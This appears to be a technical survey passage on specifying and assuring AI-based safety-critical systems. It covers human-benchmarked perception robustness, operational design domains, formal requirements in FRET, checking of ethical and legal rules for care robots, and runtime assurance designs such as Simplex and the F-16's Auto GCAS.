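A vehicle's stopping distance determines how far ahead it must detect obstacles, but no similar calculation gives the amount of frost or blur its neural network should tolerate. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes human eyesight as the reference. Under this proposal, if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the software's decisions either.

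To set numerical limits, Hu and colleagues measured visual change on a scale from 0 (no visible loss of quality) to 1 (loss of all visual information). About 2,000 people saw original and distorted images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they showed a car. For each of eight distortions, the researchers then found the amount of change at which human accuracy dropped significantly, which was 0.84 for frost. The resulting requirement is that a network's accuracy on images with frost up to 0.84 must be at least as high as on the originals. A second type of requirement compares the network's answers before and after the distortion, so testers can check it without knowing the right answers. Its limit for frost is 0.91.

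None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came very close. The best network in the frost test lost 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, while another, tested on small, low-resolution images, lost 8 points when the contrast changed.

A requirement written this way limits how much a distortion may harm a network's performance but not how poor that performance may be to begin with. In Hu and colleagues' own illustration, a network passes by correctly classifying one in three original images and one in three brightened ones. Developers also need an absolute limit, such as the per-encounter limit above.

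Later work has revised the comparison between people and networks. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, tested 7,718 people on 14 distortions, each ranging from an intact image to an unrecognisable one, and found that no network matched people throughout. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six artificial distortions, such as mosaics of other pictures, that models were unlikely to have seen in training. The best models equalled or beat the best of the 19 people who took the same test in a laboratory.

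Human performance is therefore an attainable minimum for at least some image tasks. It is uncertain how far this applies to driving. In both studies people sorted single images into 16 categories, whereas a driver watches a moving scene and has to judge where a person is going. Most of the distortions also alter the whole image, which does not reproduce the effect of a van hiding half of a pedestrian. Human eyesight is also not a sensible upper limit for a car with radar or laser sensors, which can detect people in complete darkness.

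### Specifying the operating conditions

Every perception requirement holds only within an operational design domain, so engineers have to specify the domain as carefully as the requirement. ISO 34503, a 2023 standard for automated road vehicles, provides a common structure for this with three main categories. The entries below are for an imaginary campus shuttle.

| Category | What it covers | Entry for the shuttle |
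|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones, roads, junctions, permanent and temporary structures | Mapped campus roads without roundabouts or roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, airborne particles, light, connectivity | Daylight, no rain or snow, a working data link |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users and the vehicle itself | Pedestrians, cyclists and cars; shuttle below 25 km/h |

The standard gives developers the categories, but they have to choose the limits and define how to measure each one. A limit such as "no rain" is of little use until the developer decides how many drops on which sensor count as rain.

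A list of permitted ranges is often not enough. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) distinguish a domain's taxonomy (its parameters and their ranges) from its ontology (how the parameters depend on each other). A developer might allow the shuttle 25 km/h on dry roads but only 15 km/h on wet ones. Separate ranges for speed and wetness cannot express this rule. Experts can write a few such rules, but they struggle when many parameters interact, as they do in weather.

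Christensen and colleagues derive the domain from recorded data instead. Their main input is a set of records that describe conditions inside the domain with numbers such as altitude and speed. Developers can add records of conditions that are definitely outside it. They must also state the resolution of the recording equipment, the share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake, and how closely an outside record may resemble the domain.

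The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It sets aside some of the inside records for calibration and merges duplicates among the rest.
2. It places a bell-shaped function around each remaining record, with the value 1 at the record itself and lower values further away. Records with close neighbours get wider bells than isolated ones.
3. It combines the bells into one score, α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(x)), where αᵢ(x) is the value of the i-th bell at condition x. Two bells with a value of 0.6 at the same point give 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84.
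4. It checks the outside records. If one scores too high, the algorithm shrinks the bell that contributes most and checks again.
5. It uses the calibration records to set the threshold above which a condition counts as inside.

The aviation test used two experimental collision-avoidance systems, one that advises pilots to climb or descend and one that advises them to turn. Their true domains were known, so Christensen and colleagues could check the result on a million sample conditions. More than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted were inside the true domain. But with the threshold set to exclude at most 10% of conditions like those in the recordings, it accepted only 59% of the valid conditions for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large parts of either domain.

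The method follows gaps in the data much better than a simple envelope around all the records does. In a test with a forbidden region in the middle of the vertical domain, the envelope wrongly accepted 55% of the points in that region. The method accepted 4%, and 0.6% once it had outside records from the region.

Erring towards exclusion is safer, though a system that has to stop in half of all valid conditions would be of little use. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that the result shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If the recordings include dangerous conditions that happened to end well, these become part of the domain. The method also did poorly in an artificial test with five parameters and few records, where at a fixed threshold the derived region hardly overlapped with the true one. A street scene has far more than five relevant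 parameters, and several, such as how a road crew has arranged its cones, are not numbers.

### From an English sentence to a formula

Once engineers have settled range, conditions and limits, they still have to write sentences that everyone reads in the same way. "The car must brake promptly when it detects a pedestrian" leaves open how soon, and whether the car may release the brake while the person is still there. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), which is free to use, accepts requirements only in a restricted form of English with fixed slots. A requirement for the car might be:

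*Whenever pedestrian_confirmed the brake_controller shall within 0.3 seconds satisfy brake_commanded.*

The slots are the condition (pedestrian_confirmed), the component (brake_controller), the timing (within 0.3 seconds) and the response (brake_commanded). An optional slot for scope can limit the sentence to a mode of operation, such as driverless driving. FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds at different times. With *p* for the condition and *b* for the response, the formula is in essence

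G (p → F[0, 0.3] b).

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and F[0, 0.3] means "at some moment in the next 0.3 seconds". While the system reports a pedestrian, the controller must never go longer than 0.3 seconds without issuing a braking command.

If the engineer writes "when" instead of "whenever", FRET triggers the requirement only at the moment the condition becomes true. A brief tap on the brake would then satisfy the requirement, even if the pedestrian stayed in the road. FRET explains the meaning of each sentence in words and diagrams, so an engineer can notice the difference before anyone writes code. Other tools can use FRET's formulas for proofs or for monitoring the system during operation.

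This precision does not extend to perception. In the formula, *p* is only a true-or-false value, and nothing connects it to an actual person. If the network misses a pedestrian, *p* stays false, and the car can run the person over and still meet the requirement.

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) presents a logic for stating requirements on the objects that a perception system reports from one image to the next. One example requirement is that a car driving towards the vehicle in the current image must also exist in the previous one. A violation suggests that the system overlooked the car a moment earlier. Testers can run such a check on any recording without labelling it by hand, but it finds only inconsistencies, so it cannot detect that the system has missed a person in every image.

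### When requirements fall behind

A precise requirement can become wrong when the hardware changes, even if nobody edits the requirement. If a supplier replaces the car's camera with one that has a wider field of view and the same number of pixels, a pedestrian at 40 metres covers fewer pixels than before. The old test results then no longer show that the system meets the requirement.

Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers between March and June 2025 about changes of this sort in the car industry. They describe the result as requirements debt: incomplete, ambiguous or outdated requirements that pile up and make later work harder. From the interviews they identify several ways in which it builds up:

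- Semantic drift: developers retrain a network or add an ability, such as predicting where people will walk, and the written requirements no longer match what the system does.
- Validation backlog: software changes faster than teams can test it again.
- Calibration debt: a sensor changes, but the team postpones adjusting the software that combines it with other sensors.
- Assurance lag: standards and methods of risk analysis change, and the safety evidence still reflects the old ones.
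- Diverging variants: each country adjusts its tests, so several versions of a requirement exist side by side without clear links between them.

One machine-learning engineer said that a loss of performance is acceptable if it is "justified by an improvement somewhere else". This rule is sensible only if the requirements state which losses matter more, for example that better detection by day cannot make up for worse detection at night.

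The study shows that these mechanisms are plausible, but not how common or costly they are. Saeeda and Abraham did not measure debt in any project. They asked about changing requirements and connected the answers to debt during the analysis. Some of the support is thin. For the claim that new computing hardware makes old test evidence obsolete, they quote a single remark about quantum computers. They chose the participants for their expertise, mostly from the Swedish car industry. They report 13 companies, but their list of interviewees names only 11.

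### Requirements derived from failures

Saeeda and Abraham recommend keeping requirements consistent with data and models but do not test a method for this. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) propose REAL, a procedure in which test failures prompt changes. It starts from a standard relation in requirements engineering, D, S ⊨ R, which means that if the assumptions about the surroundings (D) hold and the machine behaves as specified (S), then the requirement (R) is met. When a test shows that R is not met, engineers have to decide whether to change D, S or R.

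Engineers first search for failures in a simulator. A grammar defines which pedestrians, weather and movements a test may combine, and an evolutionary algorithm favours combinations that lead to collisions or needless braking. The engineers discard failures from unrealistic conditions, such as extreme fog, and group the rest by the obstacle that caused them. They can then retrain the network, change the software around it, or rewrite the requirement or the assumptions.

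Bennaceur and colleagues tried this on a simulated car with YOLOv5, an image detector from 2020. The detector consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger braking. The requirement to detect pedestrians relied on the assumption that they are visible, which did not specify how large they had to appear. Fog was a second obstacle, and bright clothing and background clutter formed a third.

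Bennaceur and colleagues compared several repairs. A larger version of the detector was more accurate but still braked too late at short distances. They attribute this to its longer processing time, but the extra time was only 1.6 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h moves about 2 centimetres, so something else is probably the cause. Retraining with 1,000 labelled images of children cut collisions in the failing scenarios from 100% to zero in normal weather, and the car also began to brake successfully in fog. Retraining with only 50 images had almost no effect. In another repair, they left the network unchanged and made the car brake gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85%. The car then hit the child in 2 of 25 runs instead of all 25. They do not report how much needless braking this caused.

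Finally, they rewrote the requirement to include explicit limits on visibility, processing time and confidence, and weaker guarantees where the detector is unsure. Ordinary debugging would leave out this step. An engineer who only retrains the network fixes the problem with children but leaves the next team with the same vague requirement.

The evaluation did not compare REAL with other procedures, so it does not show that REAL works better. Retraining and cautious braking are standard repairs that a team could have chosen without it. The number of runs was also small, with only five for each type of pedestrian in the original fog experiment. Even five successes out of five are compatible with a true failure rate of 45%.

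Developers who can narrow the assumptions instead of repairing the machine may also dismiss an awkward failure as unrealistic. Bennaceur and colleagues required the car to handle 50% fog but treated extreme fog as outside its domain, and another team might set the limit lower. Bennaceur and colleagues want stakeholders to make such judgements, but no stakeholders or practitioners took part in the evaluation.

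## How are social, legal and ethical expectations made checkable?

A care robot may have to decide whether to call an ambulance for someone who has fallen and does not want one. The right choice depends on the law and on what people expect of a robot in their home, so engineers cannot calculate it the way they can calculate, from a car's speed and brakes, how far ahead the car must detect a pedestrian. Researchers call expectations of this kind SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) requirements.

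Most published guidance offers only principles. *RE-centric Recommendations for the Development of Trustworthy(er) Autonomous Systems* (Ronanki, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2023) compared the EU's AI Act, then a draft, with four other sets of guidelines and found that they define similar ideas differently and that developers lack instructions they can act on. For example, before a tester can check whether a robot respects human autonomy, someone must decide what the robot has to do to show that respect.

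### From a principle to a rule

Townsend and colleagues published a method for this in 2022. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, build it into a longer process and apply it to ALMI, a prototype home robot. ALMI helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook, and it calls for help in an emergency. For falls, the steps are roughly these:

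1. Developers list what the robot can sense and do. It can detect a person on the floor, receive a smoke alarm, ask a question and call emergency support.
2. Ethicists, lawyers, regulators, users and engineers choose the principles that these abilities affect. Calling for help protects the user, but calling against the user's will limits their autonomy.
3. For each principle they choose a proxy, something the robot can check or do that stands in for it. The user's assent, which the robot can obtain through voice recognition, stands in for autonomy.
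4. They write rules that connect events, proxies and actions.

If a rule needs an ability that the robot lacks, the developers have to add the ability or give up the rule.

The rules follow the fixed form *when* an event occurs, *then* the robot must respond *within* a given time, *unless* a condition holds. This resembles the restricted English of NASA's FRET but provides more support for exceptions, which the researchers call defeaters. An exception can prescribe a different response or cancel the rule. If several exceptions apply, the last one listed takes precedence.

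*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) applies this order to a robot that leads diabetes patients through exercises. When a patient stops exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks how they want to continue. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, the robot suspends the session and alerts a nurse, regardless of the other conditions.

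Two of ALMI's rules, with a later revision of one of them, read as follows in plain words:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | (no exception) |
| Fall, original | A person is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | The person does not assent: do not call for 4 minutes |
| Fall, revised | A person is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | The person is responsive and does not assent: do not call for 1 minute |

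### Rules that clash and rules that add nothing

The original fall rule forbids the call when the user is unconscious and needs it most, because an unconscious person cannot assent. Calinescu and colleagues class this as over-restrictiveness, because the rules prevent the robot from doing something it exists to do. Their revision forbids the call only if the person is responsive. The robot then needs a way to check responsiveness, for instance by asking "Are you okay?" and using a neural network to detect a reply.

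The original rule also clashes with the smoke rule. Suppose a user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The smoke rule requires a call by minute 3, but the fall rule forbids one until minute 4, so the robot will break a rule whatever it does. Any alarm in the first two minutes after the fall causes this clash. Calinescu and colleagues put the limit at three minutes, but an alarm after two and a half still leaves half a minute in which the robot may call. Each rule is sensible by itself, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time could easily miss the clash. Shortening the ban to one minute removes it, because even if the alarm sounds at the moment of the fall, the robot has until minute 2 to call.

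A rule is redundant if other rules already imply it. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dressing robot that must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request unless the user is underdressed. A second rule, with the same exception, requires the robot to signal immediately that it will open them, and a third requires it to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. Together, these two rules make the 30-minute rule redundant. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) treats redundancy as the least severe problem, but one that makes later changes harder to manage.

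### How a checker finds these problems

*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) translates each rule into a small process that reacts to events and clock ticks. A model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of steps, then examines two such processes together and reports a conflict if they can reach a point where neither can continue. With ALMI's rules, this happens when the smoke rule's deadline arrives while the fall rule still forbids the call.

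Checking rules in pairs can miss problems that arise only among three or more. Feng and colleagues therefore translate the whole set of rules into logic and use a satisfiability solver, a program that either finds a case meeting all the given constraints or proves that none exists. Here, a case is a timed sequence of events with the value of every condition at each moment.

| Problem | Question for the solver | Answer that reveals the problem |
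|---|---|---|
| Conflict in every situation | Can the event that triggers this rule occur while the robot obeys all the rules? | No |
| Conflict in some situations | Can the robot obey every rule so far and still reach a point where another rule blocks a required response? | Yes |
| Redundancy | Can the robot break this rule while it obeys all the others? | No |
| Over-restrictiveness | Can the robot do what it is for and obey all the rules? | No |
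| Insufficiency | Can the robot obey all the rules and still do a stated harm? | Yes |

When the solver finds a case, the tool displays the sequence of events. When the solver proves that no case exists, the tool traces the proof back to the rules and highlights the responsible clauses, so a lawyer or nurse doesn't have to read any logic. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes an editor in which stakeholders can write rules and run all five checks themselves. The search for conflicts in particular situations is incomplete because it leaves out conflicts that arise without a blocked response.

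### What the case studies found

| Study | Systems | Rules | Conflicts | Redundancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getir Yaman and colleagues | Firefighting drone | 17 | 8 | 22 |
| Getir Yaman and colleagues | Dressing robot | 21 | 3 | 6 |
| Feng and colleagues | Nine systems, including ALMI | 233 | 20 | 8 |

Five experts in fields such as law, ethics and psychology wrote most of the rules for the drone and the dressing robot, and they confirmed that every reported problem was real. After repairs, nine rules remained for the drone and 16 for the dressing robot. The experts had first worked separately, and the dressing robot's conflicts arose because they had written the same rule under different names. The problems thus came mostly from merging the experts' lists rather than from moral dilemmas.

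The eight stakeholders who wrote the rules that Feng and colleagues examined had already reviewed them by hand. Each conflict the solver found depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions that a system monitored, which explains why people had missed it. The solver also found two cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 of insufficiency, or gaps in the rules. These gaps made up more than half of the 68 genuine problems in the results (the abstract gives 62). Stakeholders rejected six more reported gaps as spurious, sometimes after long discussion, for example about whether it is bad for patients to disconnect sensors that track their health. They added a rule in 60% of repairs.

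This suggests that the tool is most useful for prompting people to notice what they left out, though it can find a gap only if someone has described the relevant harm. The evidence is not independent, because the stakeholders were co-authors of the paper. There was also no control group working without the tool.

Feng and colleagues' solver took less than a minute per system on a laptop, but the pairwise method slows down sharply as deadlines grow. When deadlines were eight times as long as the experts had set, the redundancy check for the full set of dressing-robot rules did not finish in six hours on a large server.

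### Consistent rules that are still wrong

A clean result means that the checker found no conflicting or redundant rules, and that the rules allow the good behaviour and exclude the bad behaviour that people described. Consistent rules may still be wrong. For example, a rule forbidding the care robot ever to call for help would conflict with nothing if it were the only rule.

ALMI's revised fall rule illustrates the difference. After one minute, it no longer forbids a call that the user has clearly refused. This time limit removes the clash with the smoke rule, but Calinescu and colleagues do not explain why a refusal should lapse after a minute. In Feng and colleagues' version of the language, a rule's conditions keep the values they had when the event occurred, so if a user refuses help and faints two minutes later, the rule still does not require a call.

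One of the dressing robot's rules appears to mean the opposite of what its writers intended. It requires the robot to call for support within a minute of a fall, unless the user does not assent, unless there is an emergency. Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that an emergency should override the lack of assent. But in their language, an exception with no response of its own cancels the rule, so the robot would have no duty to call in an emergency. The rule passed the consistency check, and the model checker confirmed that the robot's design obeyed it. Only a person who knows the rule's purpose can notice such a mistake. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates rules of this type into classical logic, likewise calls an ethical review of the whole system essential.

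Once the rules are correct, the robot also has to follow them. In one design for ALMI, a checker showed that the robot could abandon its kitchen errand too slowly after a fall, so that the call came after five minutes instead of four. De Sanctis and colleagues developed software that applies nine rules while the robot is running. In 750 simulated tests, it always chose the expected action and added an average of 76 milliseconds. The testers supplied the conditions directly, so these results do not show that a robot can recognise a patient in pain. The team tried only the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, without its time limits.

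### Explanations and logs as requirements

Abeywickrama and colleagues say trustworthiness can depend on explainability and accountability to different users, among other factors. All five guideline documents that Ronanki and colleagues compare define accountability and make recommendations about it, but one of them, the Japanese guidelines, does not discuss explainability.

"The robot shall be explainable" is as hard to test as "detect pedestrians". A usable requirement states who needs the explanation, which decision it concerns and what the robot must record to provide it. For the fall rule, a developer might start with these entries:

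| Who asks | About which decision | Explanation | What the robot must log |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | It called for help | It asked a question and detected no answer | The question, its time and any sound it picked up |
| Carer | It did not call | The user refused help, and when | The reply and how the software classified it |
| Investigator | It called too late | Which component caused the delay | Times of all events and actions, values of all conditions, the clause applied, software and rule versions |
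| Regulator | It calls despite refusals | How often, and under which clause | Outcomes in a format that allows comparison between robots |

The robot also has to log decisions not to act, because otherwise an investigator can't tell whether it respected a user's refusal or its software failed. If it never noticed the fall, no rule applied, so the log of rules is empty. An investigator would then need sensor recordings, but continuous video from someone's bedroom is a serious intrusion. Stakeholders therefore have to agree on how long the robot keeps recordings and who may see them. De Sanctis and colleagues include a rule on access, under which the robot shares a user's data on request unless consent is missing or the person asking is not authorised.

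Written rules make part of the explanation easy, because the robot can name the clause it followed. Farrell and colleagues, for example, describe DAISY, a prototype triage robot for emergency departments that applies rules specified by clinicians to vital signs, symptoms and other patient data, and suggests diagnoses and investigations. Clinicians can examine its reasoning and make the final judgement. Such explanations do not cover how the robot perceives its surroundings. The care robot can report that it called because the user did not respond, but not why its neural network missed a faint "no".

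A duty to explain can also be a rule. The experts wrote one for the dressing robot that requires it to give users information on request, and to refer them to a human carer if it lacks the information or may not disclose it. Getir Yaman and colleagues could not check the design against this rule because the robot they had modelled had no such function.

Accountability requires someone to answer for the robot's rules, as well as a record of its actions. De Sanctis and colleagues published their expert interviews and the successive versions of their rules, so readers can see who asked for a change and why. A manufacturer could keep a similar record that names the person who approved each version.

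### Whose values, and in which context?

Critics can object that a formal rule makes a contested value look like a technical fact. Under one rule, the dressing robot selects clothing partly by the user's gender, unless the user advises otherwise. The experts labelled this rule as respect for cultural norms, but other people would find the default disrespectful. Ronanki and colleagues warn that designers' personal views can influence how a value becomes a norm. The choice of experts matters for the same reason. De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four experts, all researchers in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC methods, although the rules were for patients and nurses.

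People can agree on a rule even when they disagree about the values behind it. One of those experts thought the consent clause in the data-sharing rule expressed a legal requirement, and two others thought it protected autonomy, but all three could accept the clause. This helps only where different values lead to the same action, and they may not when a user is lying injured on the floor and refuses help.

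A stronger reply is that a robot without written rules also acts on somebody's values, but they are hidden in its training data and default settings. People can read, dispute and change a written rule, which is a good reason to write the rules down, though it does not settle whose view should prevail. Calinescu and colleagues call for better methods of negotiation and regard cancelling a project as a positive outcome if stakeholders cannot agree. However, a company that has already paid for the robot may look for stakeholders who will agree instead of cancelling the project.

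Context is harder to deal with. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance, and they concede that it is hard to say when a ruleset is sufficient. Even short rules for people rely on judgement. Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, for example, tells drivers who have overtaken to return to the left as soon as they can without cutting in. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that much of a learner driver's training goes into such special cases.

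Stakeholders often add context to a rule by writing exceptions. The dressing robot in Feng and colleagues' study has 39 exceptions in 31 rules. But an exception works only if someone thought of the situation and the robot can detect it. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be true to a degree. This suits a condition such as "distressed" better than a yes-or-no value, but people still have to decide how much distress justifies a given loss of privacy.

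The rules also don't have to cover everything if they only set limits on a robot that has other safeguards. For this reason, De Sanctis and colleagues assign severe medical problems to the robot's main program. Their software can load new rules while the robot is running, so a care home could adapt the rules to a new resident. Every such change can introduce a new clash. Calinescu and colleagues list as an open problem how to adapt the rules in use without losing the guarantees established during development.

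## How can a design keep an unpredictable component within safe limits?

A neural network that steers a drone may break a well-written rule in a situation nobody tested. Engineers can limit the damage by placing a simpler program between the network and the motors and giving it the power to overrule the network. They call this design runtime assurance.

Separating safety from other functions is an older idea than neural networks. *Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) describes automatic shuttle trains in which a fixed controller usually ensures safety, while commands computed during the journey adapt the service to passenger numbers and comfort.

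### Taking control and giving it back

Runtime assurance works as a cycle that repeats many times a second:

1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network or a person, proposes a command such as "fly forward".
2. A runtime monitor checks whether a trusted backup controller could still keep the machine safe if this command went ahead.
3. If it could, a switch passes the command on unchanged. If not, the switch sends the backup controller's command to the motors instead.
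4. The backup controller carries out a simple manoeuvre that engineers have verified, such as braking to a hover.
5. Once a release condition is met, the switch returns control to the complex controller.

The monitor has to look ahead because an accident can become unavoidable before it happens. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The system must therefore switch to its backup manoeuvre while that manoeuvre can still keep it safe.

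Designers should also choose the release condition carefully. If the normal controller regains control as soon as the drone has slowed slightly, it may speed the drone up again, and control may switch back and forth several times a second. This "chattering" wears out parts and is unpleasant for passengers. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs that keep the backup in control for a fixed time, until the machine reaches a particular state, or until a human operator has assessed the problem.

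Because the monitor does not depend on how the complex controller works, engineers do not have to verify the safety mechanism again each time developers retrain a network. Frequent updates therefore complicate approval much less. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers should still have some confidence in the complex controller when they use runtime assurance.

### A drone approaching a wall

Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at v = 5 m/s. The backup controller takes t = 0.2 seconds to have an effect and then brakes at a = 4 m/s². The stopping distance is

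d = vt + v²/(2a) = 5 × 0.2 + 25/8 ≈ 4.1 metres.

If engineers expect the distance sensor to be wrong by at most 1 metre, they add a 1-metre margin, so the monitor switches when the measured distance falls to 5.1 metres. The table shows five cases.

| Case | True distance at the switch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor is accurate | 5.1 m | Drone stops 1 m from the wall |
| Sensor reads 0.5 m too far | 4.6 m | Drone stops 0.5 m from the wall |
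| Sensor reads 1.5 m too far | 3.6 m | Drone hits the wall at 2 m/s |
| Sensor reads 4.5 m too far | 0.6 m | Drone hits the wall at 5 m/s, before it starts to brake |
| Sensor is accurate, but the complex controller accelerates at 4 m/s² during the 0.2 seconds | 5.1 m | Drone hits the wall at about 1.1 m/s |

Errors beyond the margin quickly become serious. Half a metre too much means the drone reaches the wall at 40% of its original speed. If the wall is glass and the sensor does not detect it, the monitor never switches.

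In the last case, the error is in the formula, which assumes that the drone keeps a steady speed until the brakes take effect. The complex controller may still be in command during that time. If it accelerates the drone, the drone reaches 5.8 m/s and needs 5.3 metres to stop. Engineers who do not trust a controller therefore have to allow for the worst command it could give.

The formula also limits the drone's speed. If its sensor has a range of 10 metres, the drone must stay below about 7.7 m/s to be able to stop before hitting a wall that comes into range.

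Engineers can calculate in advance which combinations of distance and speed are safe for one drone and one wall, but this becomes impractical for an aircraft above mountains. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current position and check whether the path stays clear. Hobbs and colleagues point out that these predictions become more sensitive to noise as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

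### Contracts between components

The numbers in the drone calculation depend on different parts, which may come from different suppliers. A contract states what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. For the drone, the contracts might be:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor | An opaque wall and little dust | An error of at most 1 m and a new reading every 0.05 s |
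| Speed limiter | A correct speed reading | A speed of at most 5 m/s, whatever the complex controller commands |
| Monitor and switch | A sensor error of at most 1 m | A switch to the backup within 0.05 s of a reading of 5.1 m or less |
| Backup controller and motors | Normal load, light wind, working motors | Braking at 4 m/s² within 0.1 s of the switch |

Together, these guarantees imply that the drone stops just short of the wall. The delays add up to 0.2 seconds, and the speed limiter prevents the acceleration in the last case above.

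Engineers can also use the contracts to see what a change will break. If a customer attaches a heavier camera, the drone may brake at only 3 m/s². It then needs 5.2 metres to stop, so it touches the wall even with a perfect sensor. An engineer can find this problem before the drone flies by comparing the new load with the backup controller's assumptions.

Contracts are harder to write for learned components, because their developers can promise only a success rate. Farrell and colleagues therefore want contracts to include uncertainty, operating ranges and confidence, in a form that software can check. The running system could then react when an assumption fails, for example by slowing down in thick dust. They expect languages for writing such contracts to take another 10 to 20 years. Until then, designers would do better to rely on components that can guarantee a firm safety limit, such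 as the speed limiter.

### From Simplex to an aviation standard

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace runtime assurance to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 for safely upgrading running control systems. In 2001 Sha applied it to aerospace and described the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". In 2013 Clark and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory called the same idea "run time assurance".

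The standards organisation ASTM turned the idea into a standard, F3269, in 2017, but only for unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also apply to some aspects of crewed aircraft. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to the approach DO-178C requires for software, which is to show through the development process that a complex function is safe.

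The standard adds an input manager to the basic Simplex design to check data from untrusted sources before the monitor uses them. It also requires the monitor, switch and backup to meet the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. For example, if a neural network does a job that calls for level A, those three parts must meet level A.

The third addition requires developers to list the conditions in which they want the complex function to operate. For each condition, they need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If the drone's backup can hover only in winds below 10 m/s, for example, the developers must provide another backup for stronger winds or forbid flights in them.

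An aircraft may need several monitors, and these can trigger conflicting actions. If the battery is nearly empty while the drone is above a crowd, one monitor may trigger a landing and another may trigger continued flight. The standard requires a clear order of priority but leaves developers to choose it. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to revise the standard, say that such conflicts need more research.

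One of the standard's examples is a machine-learning autopilot with two layers of protection. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a backup function takes over, and the human pilot can still disengage the autopilot or take the controls. Another example is ALAADy, a German Aerospace Center project on cargo drones, in which the backup ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area. Ending the flight is acceptable because the drone flies over unpopulated land, where a crash is unlikely to hurt anyone.

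### A system that has saved pilots

Runtime assurance has its strongest operational record in F-16 fighters, where the complex controller is the pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service with the US Air Force in late 2014. It uses the aircraft's position and performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether a recovery manoeuvre would still clear the ground. At the last moment, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

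Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Before Auto GCAS entered service, testers completed 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from pilots flying F-16s into the ground. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the US Navy would soon start fitting the system to its Super Hornet and Growler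 jets.

Both counts come from organisations that developed the system, and a count of rescues does not measure how often it failed to act. Still, it is hard to credit the 2016 rescue to anything but the system, because the pilot was unconscious and the aircraft was diving. It is less clear how far this success carries over to other machines. Auto GCAS uses a map of terrain that does not move, and it does not have to recognise anything in a camera image. A driverless car has to recognise a pedestrian who steps into the road, and it cannot look up the pedestrian's position on a map.

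### Two ways to organise decisions

Runtime assurance determines which command reaches the motors. Designers must also decide how to organise the software that chooses the machine's next action. Farrell and colleagues compare two established ways to do this.

The first is a loop called MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with shared knowledge. A mine-inspection drone built this way might measure its battery charge, work out that it cannot finish the route, plan a shorter one and fly it. The shared knowledge would include a map and a model of how fast the battery drains. The loop mainly helps a system adapt to change.

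The other is the belief–desire–intention (BDI) agent, which keeps explicit records of what it takes to be true, what it is trying to achieve and which plan it has chosen. The same drone might record the belief that the radio link is lost and the goals of finishing the inspection and getting home. If the way back is clear, a rule for that situation would then make flying home its intention. Investigators can read these records afterwards, so a BDI agent's decisions are easier to explain than those of a network that produces only a steering command.

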